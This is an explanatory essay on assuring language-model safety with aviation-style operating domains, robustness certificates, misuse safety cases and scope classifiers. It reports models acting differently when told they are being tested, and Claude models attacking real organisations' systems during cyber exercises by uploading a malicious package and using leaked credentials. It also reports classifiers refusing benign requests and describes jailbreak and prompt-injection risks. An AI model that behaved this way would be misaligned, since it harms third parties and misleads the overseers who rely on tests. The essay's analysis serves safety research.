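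*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a small, tentative experiment that found an effect in the more worrying direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The two findings are compatible, since that line also hints at what the test measures. But because a model may look better or worse in a test than in use, developers cannot correct for the difference with a fixed margin.

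### A test whose stated domain was false

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the connection was open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

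In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. An internal research model examined whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched.

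Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its later assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models for reading the evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task despite possible harm. This assessment rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited what it had seen. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about the domain.

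Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. In a later simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems. According to Anthropic, building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

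These incidents fit the aviation committee's category of inliers, inputs that seem to be inside the domain because of faulty data. The faulty data here was the statement that there was no internet access. The committee's safeguard is to compare dissimilar sources, which would have worked because ordinary software can check a world attribute such as a network connection without relying on the model. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

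## What happens when users search for inputs that make the model fail?

A failure rate measured on past conversations is an average over requests that people mostly sent without knowing the model's weaknesses. Users who want the model to fail choose requests that exploit those weaknesses, and they repeat the ones that work. Fog can hide a runway from a detector, but where and how often it forms doesn't depend on the detector's weaknesses or past failures.

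### One published prompt

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a language model receives 100 million prompts a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. That makes 100 failures a day. Someone then finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer every time and publishes it, and copies soon make up 0.01% of the traffic. These 10,000 prompts a day add 10,000 failures. If $R$ is the old failure rate, $q$ the share of copies and $s$ how often a copy succeeds, the new rate is

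$$R' = (1-q)R + qs \approx 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101.$$

This is about 100 times the old rate, although the model is unchanged, so the old estimate no longer applies.

The traffic has hardly changed either. Only one prompt in 10,000 is different, so a test of a data set's proportions would probably not detect the change. Less traffic is needed to make a developer's claim false when the claimed failure rate is lower. If the developers had claimed a 1% failure rate, the published prompt would have raised it to about 1.01%, which hardly matters.

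The developers can block the prompt once they know about it. If another like it appears every ten days and each takes a day to block, the average is still 1,000 extra failures a day, ten times the original number. The failure rate now depends mainly on how quickly people find such prompts and how quickly the developers block them, and a sample of old prompts contains almost no information about either.

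Random testing is also a poor way to find the inputs an attacker would use. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, notes that harmful changes to an input take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. For a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers, the most damaging change of a given size moves the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random change of the same size. That factor is about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers and about 1,700 for a one-megapixel colour image. A detector could therefore pass any realistic number of tests with random noise and still fail on a deliberate change too small to see.

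Research on language models also distinguishes random variation in prompts from a deliberate search for failures. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that don't change its meaning, and proposes corrections that recover much of the lost performance. These corrections should help when people phrase the same question in different ways, but the results don't show whether they help when a user tries thousands of phrasings and keeps the one that makes the model perform worst.

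### Worst-case robustness

Instead of averaging over whatever inputs arrive, developers can ask how badly the model does after the most damaging change an attacker is allowed to make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a common measure of this kind, the worst-case loss for a given budget of changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\bigl(f(x'), y\bigr)\right].$$

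The input $x$ is an ordinary one with right answer $y$, drawn from the reference distribution $D$. The set $A(x)$ contains the allowed changed versions of $x$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is. The maximum selects the worst allowed change instead of a random one, so it no longer matters how often each change occurs. However, the formula still averages over starting inputs, and an attacker who can also choose the starting image will choose one that the model handles badly.

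For images, researchers usually let $A(x)$ contain every image within a set distance of the original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, justify this limit by explaining that an attack must leave the correct answer unchanged. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, because "dog" is then correct. Limiting the distance is a rough way to keep the image looking like a cat. Resisting such small changes is only a minimum requirement, since a real attacker could put a large sticker in front of the camera. But a model that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail on less restricted ones too.

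Some networks come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a certain radius of an input will alter the answer. The network's design limits how fast its scores can change. If the scores can move by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, and the top two scores differ by $m$, the answer cannot change within a radius of

$$r = \frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to as many as two billion adjustable numbers:

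| Images | Certified radius | Right on unchanged images | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step each. The guarantee also reduces accuracy, since ordinary classifiers score far above 57% on ImageNet. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about an image will stay wrong throughout the certified radius.

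The same method doesn't carry over to language models. Their networks, called transformers, use attention layers that multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Researchers have built modified transformers with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates of comparable size.

### No agreed limit for text

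The difficulty with text starts before the mathematics. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness to attack as

$$1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f),$$

where $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of admissible attacks and Risk is the expected damage from one of them. The formula is fine, but nobody agrees on what belongs in $\mathfrak{A}$.

Rando and colleagues trace the disagreement to the goal itself. A model should never give instructions for a dangerous weapon, whatever the prompt, so an attacker can use any text, including a long conversation or a made-up story, without staying close to an original input. The measure of damage is also vague, since asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without revealing any new weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*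 (2025) points out that some benchmarks even count copyright compliance as a security property.

One could still limit how much of a request an attacker can change and see what can be proved. Several groups set the limit as a number of tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that label requests as harmful or harmless. Their method makes many copies of a request with tokens replaced at random, runs the detector on each copy and averages the results. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 substituted tokens anywhere in the request. For one based on Llama 3, it covered 6.41 if the attacker could change only a padded region at the end.

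Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead. Image researchers can add a little noise to every pixel, but there is no such thing as a little noise on a word. Their method keeps $k$ random tokens out of the request's $N$, has the model judge those, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. If an attacker has changed $R$ tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

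$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

At worst, every sample with a changed token produces the answer the attacker wants. If a share $p$ of the samples gave the right answer before the attack, at least $p - (1 - P_0)$ still do, and the vote is still correct if this is more than half. For a request of 100 tokens with $p = 0.99$, keeping 20 tokens per sample guarantees the result against two changed tokens. Keeping ten guarantees it against six, but the model then has to be right 99% of the time from ten scattered tokens.

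The condition printed in the paper is weaker, requiring only that $p$ be greater than $1 - P_0$. It would certify 18 changes with 20 tokens kept, although nearly 99% of the samples would then contain a changed token. The condition therefore can't guarantee a majority, and the certified radii calculated from it are too large. Cheng and colleagues also report a test that doesn't depend on the certificate, in which their defence cut the success rate of one class of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. A test against known attacks doesn't show how well the defence would work against new ones.

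The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing "now" to "not" can reverse a sentence, while someone can reword a request entirely and still ask for the same thing. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a good detector should then change its answer. Wang, Jin and colleagues (*CluCERT*, 2025) instead certify against changes that keep the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. This is closer to the distance limit for images, but attackers aren't limited to synonyms either.

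Some researchers are less concerned about the missing definition. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that preventing a harmful answer in every context may be easier than classifying every image correctly. They reply that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. Worst-case progress is hard to measure because skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss, so a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

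### Accident and attack under separate rules

Safety engineers have traditionally treated attacks as a separate subject. In aviation, standards such as ARP4754B and ARP4761 cover the development and safety assessment of aircraft systems. EASA deals with attacks in a separate set of objectives, based on its guidance AMC 20-42, which concerns "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the aircraft or the ground. Applicants identify the security risks that could affect safety (objective IS-01), document how they will reduce them (IS-02), and verify that the measures work (IS-03). Other EU rules cover the security of the organisations themselves. Road-vehicle standards are divided in a similar way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, while ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse.

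The division makes sense when an attacker needs a route into the system other than its ordinary inputs. For example, engineers can secure such routes by putting a password on a maintenance port and rejecting software updates that lack a valid signature. They can then assume in the safety assessment that nobody has manipulated the sensors' inputs, and rely on estimates of how often each condition occurs.

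An attack on a learned component can use the same route as ordinary input. A camera can pick up a pattern painted beside a runway along with the runway itself, without anyone interacting with the aircraft electronically. EASA still includes such "evasion" attacks among its security risks. It also asks for adversarial test cases under LM-13, a robustness objective within learning assurance, so the same problem falls under both security and learning assurance. For LM-13, developers could use an optimisation tool to search for damaging inputs and then add them to the training data.

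EASA knows of no protective measure that works in all cases, and warns that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of conventional aviation equipment. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely even under unforeseen kinds of attack. Vehicles have some natural advantages, because the attacker has to get something in front of the camera and engineers can compare the camera with another sensor. Abrecht and colleagues list sensor fusion and training on adversarial examples among the possible remedies, but warn that such training can make a network worse on ordinary images.

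A language model has fewer of these advantages. The provider can't close the text box, because it is the product. A login helps establish who is asking but not why, and a question about lethal doses may come from a pharmacist or someone planning a poisoning. When a model reads web pages or email on someone's behalf, the attacker may be a third party who hid instructions in the text (a "prompt injection"). The provider therefore has to judge the content, for instance with filters on requests and answers, and those filters are usually learned components too.

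### From how often to how much effort

Security engineers estimate how long a lock would take to break and whether its contents are worth the effort. They rarely claim that it is unbreakable. Developers of language models can similarly estimate how much effort it takes to make a model fail, instead of how often it fails.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the effort of an attack by the amount of computation it needs. Computation is easy to compare across models, but this measure does not account for practical limits such as memory, or for how serious each successful attack is. The tests also left out attacks tailored to a particular defence.

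*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses people's time as its measure. It works through the argument for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a stated threshold.

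Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get past the safeguards so that the model fulfils them, and the developer records how many requests each member succeeds with in a given time. The developer would normally ban accounts that send suspicious requests, but this would keep interrupting the test. Red-team members therefore continue after a ban, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, as measured by a separate team.

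The next step turns hours into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people persist, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

Safeguards delay success. If a novice could make $Q$ requests a day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

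$$p_{\text{with}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist if the model had never been released.

Safeguards can reduce the number of successes by making attempts take longer. In a simplified example (again with invented numbers), ten people a year start an attempt that takes 100 requests, and 10% of those who finish succeed. Without safeguards, they make five requests a day and need 20 days. If half of them persist that long, the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year. If the safeguards add a day to each request, the attempt takes 120 days. If only 2% of people persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.02 a year.

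If someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards on every request, $E(r)$ drops to almost nothing and the figure goes back towards 0.5. Clymer and colleagues plan for this case, which is the same as that of the published prompt. In their plan, the developer keeps testing after release, lets the red team search the internet and buy methods on black markets, retrains against known methods every 24 hours, and can restrict access as a last resort. The safety case assumes that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their example simulation, attempts take so long that the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a method appeared, so a correction within a month was fast enough.

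That conclusion depends on the type of harm. If a few requests over a weekend are enough to cause the harm, the developer can't react in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The conclusion also depends on the developer finding out about the method, and people who trade one privately may use it for some time before any red team buys it.

The public can also spend far more time searching than a red team can. Suppose that finding a universal method takes one person 1,000 hours on average and that people search independently. A red team that spends 500 hours in total has a 61% chance of finding nothing. If 50,000 users each try for an hour a month, they will find about 50 methods a month. Once one user publishes a method, a novice needs very little skill to use it. The argument therefore depends more on the continued testing after release than on the result before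 it.

Many of the model's inputs are expert judgements, including the number of attempts, how long people persist and the damage they would cause. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose them to err on the side of caution. Too much caution would lead to evaluations that keep raising false alarms, burdening developers for no benefit. The harmful requests must still be representative, which is harder to show when there are many routes to the same harm. Hours of human effort may also become a poor unit of measurement if attackers can automate the search.

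The argument still depends on a distribution, but it is a distribution of people, described by $a$ and $f_T$, instead of inputs. This is probably an improvement, because a newly published prompt doesn't by itself make anyone more patient or more malicious. But a provider can sample last month's prompts, and nobody has a comparable sample of people who tried to cause a catastrophe.

Finally, the developer has to keep control of the model. Clymer and colleagues consider only assistants that people use through the developer's own service. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer can't ban that user or patch or shut down their copy.

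## Can a language model be held to a narrow domain?

A general assistant has to accept almost any request, so a list of its permitted inputs would exclude very little. But a company that uses a language model for one job can list the requests the model should answer and refuse all others. Aircraft maintenance is a favourable case because the answers should come from approved documents and the users are trained staff with logins.

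### A maintenance assistant

Suppose an airline wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about one type of aircraft. Software first searches the approved documents for relevant passages. The model then writes an answer from those passages, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Following the aviation steps, the airline might write this domain:

| Item | Entry | How the airline can check it |
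|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests | Find a procedure, give a limit, list tools and parts, explain a warning | Judgement, or a learned classifier |
| Documents | Current maintenance manual, parts catalogue, service bulletins and airworthiness directives | Software compares revision numbers |
| Aircraft | Serial numbers in the airline's fleet | Software, once the mechanic enters the registration |
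| Languages | English and French | Software, less reliably for short questions |
| User roles | Licensed mechanics and maintenance planners | Login |
| Test sample | Past questions from the airline's records, plus rare and borderline ones written by engineers | Software counts them, experts judge whether they are realistic |
| Out-of-scope detector | Classifier trained on permitted and other requests | Error rates on a labelled sample |
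| Fallback | Show the passages without a written answer, or refer the mechanic to the engineering office | Ordinary software tests |
| Monitoring | Log every question and answer, and have experts grade a weekly sample | Software keeps the log, experts grade |

The document list follows *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026), which names these among the papers that technicians must consult. (An airworthiness directive is a regulator's order to correct an unsafe condition.)

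The airline can meet the requirements for documents, aircraft, roles and fallback with conventional software. It can also divide its domain far more easily than the provider of a general model can, because airliner manuals have standard chapters, such as chapter 32 for landing gear. Forty chapters, four kinds of request, two languages and two roles make 640 boxes, compared with the 500,000 categories in the earlier example of a general model. Ten questions per box would produce 6,400 answers to grade. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in every box, the airline would need about 191,000 answers, all correct. Grading them would take one expert roughly nine years at five minutes each.

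Such a domain could easily omit a detail that matters, such as the aircraft's serial number. Two aircraft of the same type may have different bolts because one has been modified. If the domain left out the serial number, a mechanic could ask a permitted question in English and get the torque value for the wrong aircraft. A topic detector would not flag the question, because it would be novelty data in the aviation committee's sense.

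The documents can also lack the answer to a permitted question. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* reports that the manual's information for technicians about tools has gaps, and warns that using the wrong tool can damage the aircraft. A language model can easily fill such a gap with a plausible tool from its general training, so the airline would have to test that the assistant says when the documents have no answer.

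Ha and Islam (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built an assistant of this kind for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. The software retrieved five pages per question, and these included the right page for 93.37% of the test questions. Retrieval and answering together took about 17 seconds and cost less than a cent.

The written answers had an average "semantic similarity" of 87.20% to the correct ones. This is a weak measure for maintenance, since two answers that differ only in a torque value can score as very similar even if one is dangerous. The questions were also synthetic, so the results don't show how well the assistant would answer mechanics' real questions.

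### Three ways to detect an out-of-scope question

A topic classifier learns from examples of permitted and forbidden requests to estimate the probability that a new request is out of scope. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained classifiers that take both a chatbot's instructions and the user's message, and predict whether the message is relevant to the instructions. The same classifier can therefore be used for a new chatbot without retraining.

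The second method uses text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists $a$ and $b$, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The maintenance assistant could compare each question with the passages in the manual and reject it if none is close enough. This should work for a question about tax law. It would probably accept "May I skip the torque check on this nut?", which is very close to the manual's text but asks for a kind of permission that the assistant must not give.

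The third method measures how improbable a text is to a language model. Perplexity summarises this for a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

Perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether a question is in scope. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose a question about baking a cake has an invented perplexity of 20, and one full of part numbers has an invented perplexity of 200. A detector that rejected improbable text would accept the first question and reject the second, even if only the second were in scope. Similarly, the image model described earlier assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to familiar photographs.

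Developers can correct for this with a second model trained on maintenance text. If its perplexity is 60 for the cake question and 50 for the parts question, the log ratios of general to specialised perplexity are

$$\log\frac{20}{60} \approx -1.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{200}{50} \approx 1.4.$$

The parts question now scores higher, as it should. But a request to skip a check would also score well, because it uses the same vocabulary as the manual.

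### Missed and wrongly refused requests

Chua and colleagues compared several detectors on 17,201 examples that GPT-4o had written:

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Flagged messages that were off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads instructions and message together | 99% | 99% |
| Classifier that embeds them separately | 95% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity with a fixed threshold | 42% | 97% |
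| Comparison with six labelled examples | 63% | 94% |
| Instructions to GPT-4o, with no detector | 97% | 94% |

Cosine similarity did poorly partly because of the threshold. Its AUC was 0.89, so a different threshold would have caught more off-topic messages but also wrongly refused more on-topic ones.

Their data had about as many off-topic messages as permitted ones. Mechanics at work would probably ask far fewer off-topic questions, so a larger share of refusals would be false alarms, as with the camera. If 100 questions in every 10,000 are off-topic, the best classifier would catch 99 of them and wrongly refuse about 99 of the other 9,900, so about half of its refusals would be wrong.

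The best classifier also did worse on data from other sources. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three other collections with the instructions of unrelated specialised chatbots, and the classifier caught between 74% and 83% of the requests. Developers can use synthetic training data to build a detector before they have any users, but testing it on data from the same generator can't show what the generator left out.

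### The nearest thing to a published ODD

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proposing an ODD for language models, though it doesn't use the term. It defines "operational safety" as a model's ability to accept or refuse requests appropriately when it has a specific purpose. Written policies state what an assistant may and must not answer, which limits it to a narrower range of requests than the provider's general rules allow.

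Their evidence comes from 21 imaginary assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each received 50 permitted questions per language and thousands of off-topic exam questions. Another model then rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Permitted questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised questions answered |
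|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Newer models are probably better at staying within a narrow domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness in automated tests where users try to override a developer's instructions. Those tests measure a related but different ability, since a disguised off-topic question need not openly contradict the instructions.

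Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the assistant's instructions after each user message. In English, this cut Llama 3.3's rate of answering disguised questions to 14.6%. In Hindi, it raised Mistral's rate of refusing permitted questions from 33% to 81%. The maintenance airline would therefore have to test its safeguards separately in French.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. A human-resources assistant built on Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. The airline could avoid this by starting a new conversation for every question, but mechanics could then no longer ask follow-up questions such as "and on the left side?"

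The proposal is incomplete as an ODD. It has a written boundary and tests on both sides, but no reference distribution and nothing like a serial number or document revision. The tests also provide little evidence about the boundary itself, because three annotators had to agree that each permitted question was in domain, and the researchers replaced questions that were judged out of domain. Aviation engineers would want to keep the borderline questions because they resemble edge cases.

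### Classifier safeguards at AI companies

AI companies already run scope detectors on a large scale, but mostly to stop general assistants from answering a small range of forbidden requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The maintenance assistant should answer only a small range of requests, so its detector has to block everything else.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a product released in 2025, describes two-stage screening. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether that content is dangerous. The first stage caught 96% of biology content, and about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't biology. These false alarms do little harm because they only trigger the second check. On deliberately hard examples, the second stage missed 16% of the content it should have caught, and 35% of its flags were wrong.

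Anthropic has published refusal rates for its safeguards on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the safeguards added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Its first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

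Most of that improvement was already present in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, for which they report a refusal rate of 0.073%. The figures also exclude harmful requests that the system missed in ordinary traffic, which nobody had labelled. The evidence on misses comes from about 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, in which testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

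A system that refuses few ordinary requests may still refuse many on sensitive subjects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to Claude Opus 5. An input classifier stopped 794 of them, including 517 that the tests' creators had labelled benign. An airline whose manuals discuss toxic fluids might see a refusal rate between those for ordinary and sensitive requests, and would have to measure it.

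Claude Fable 5 is the most ODD-like example. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, including a margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Blocked requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the rules defining the boundary, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic started with a narrow domain and widened it, as a vehicle developer might exclude night driving until there is enough evidence to include it. Professional work in virology and toxicology remained outside the domain.

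The boundary can also interfere with testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some of their prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Their scores therefore measure a combination of a classifier and two models.

### Language models in regulated work

The best-known attempt in aviation is Airbus's agreement with the French company Mistral AI. Airbus (2026) announced on 28 May that it would buy licences for Mistral's full range of products, with the option of running the models on its own premises. It listed uses including producing technical documents and supporting engineers during development, testing and certification. Airbus spoke only of "exploring" uses for models on board aircraft, such as object recognition.

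An Airbus specialist expects the partnership's first applications to be in documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). By November the partners had extended their work to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Airbus's announcement gives no operating domain or error rate, so it is evidence of commercial interest, not of an assurance method.

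Spaceflight is moving in the same direction. The European Space Agency (ESA) signed a letter of intent with Mistral in September (ESA, 2026). The two already work together on Orbit, an assistant for engineers. ESA wants systems that people can trace and audit, and wants people to keep making the technical decisions.

Ryan reports that the finalists in a competition for AI systems at EASA's conference that month included one that helps pilots compare options and another that helps engineers show compliance with regulations. The developer of the first stresses that the pilot still decides. The descriptions don't make clear whether either system uses a language model.

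In most of these uses, a qualified person decides whether to act on the output. This makes an error less likely to harm the aircraft, provided the person checks the output first. A mechanic who opens the cited page can catch a wrong torque value, but may stop opening it after the assistant has been right 500 times in a row.

### A general model inside a narrow product

Defining a domain for one job doesn't remove the model's other abilities. The maintenance assistant could still write poems or code if a disguised request got past the detector. Most such failures would be embarrassing but harmless. Lei and colleagues argue, however, that answering a forbidden question is a loss of control that could matter elsewhere.

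The airline can reduce this risk most effectively by limiting the output. If the model only chooses which exact passages from the approved documents the software shows, the worst possible result is the wrong passage. Engineers could list all the possible outputs, as they can for the collision-avoidance table. But the assistant could not combine two procedures into one answer or explain a warning in simpler words, and those abilities are much of the reason for using a language model.

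An on-topic request can also be unsafe. A mechanic who has missed an inspection might ask which records would reveal it. A saboteur with a stolen login could ask about a critical part in the same words as an honest colleague. The more common problem is probably a confidently wrong answer to an honest question, which no scope detector can help with.

Narrowing a model's domain also gives up the breadth of use that general-purpose providers sell. Airbus bought licences to use one supplier's models across aircraft, helicopters, defence and space. Each safety-related use would need its own domain, test sample and monitoring, and the customer would have to do much of that work. Chua and colleagues note that "off-topic" loses its meaning when a chatbot's instructions are as open as "Chat about anything", so their method is of little use to providers of general assistants.

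One reply is that regulators approve a particular use of a model rather than the model itself. An airline would ask for approval of a maintenance assistant with a stated role, without anyone having to show that the model was safe for every conversation. EASA's planned second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, is consistent with this approach. The reply is mostly right and makes the problem much smaller, but only to the extent that the surrounding software actually confines the model to the approved use. The limits on documents, users and outputs therefore deserve more weight than an instruction to stay on topic.

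It also assumes that the approved model is the one that answers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to another model. A manual page about a hazardous chemical or the security of an onboard network could conceivably trigger a switch in the middle of a repair, leaving the airline relying on a model it might never have tested. To prevent this, the airline could block answers from any other model, or run a fixed version on its own computers, as Airbus's licences allow.
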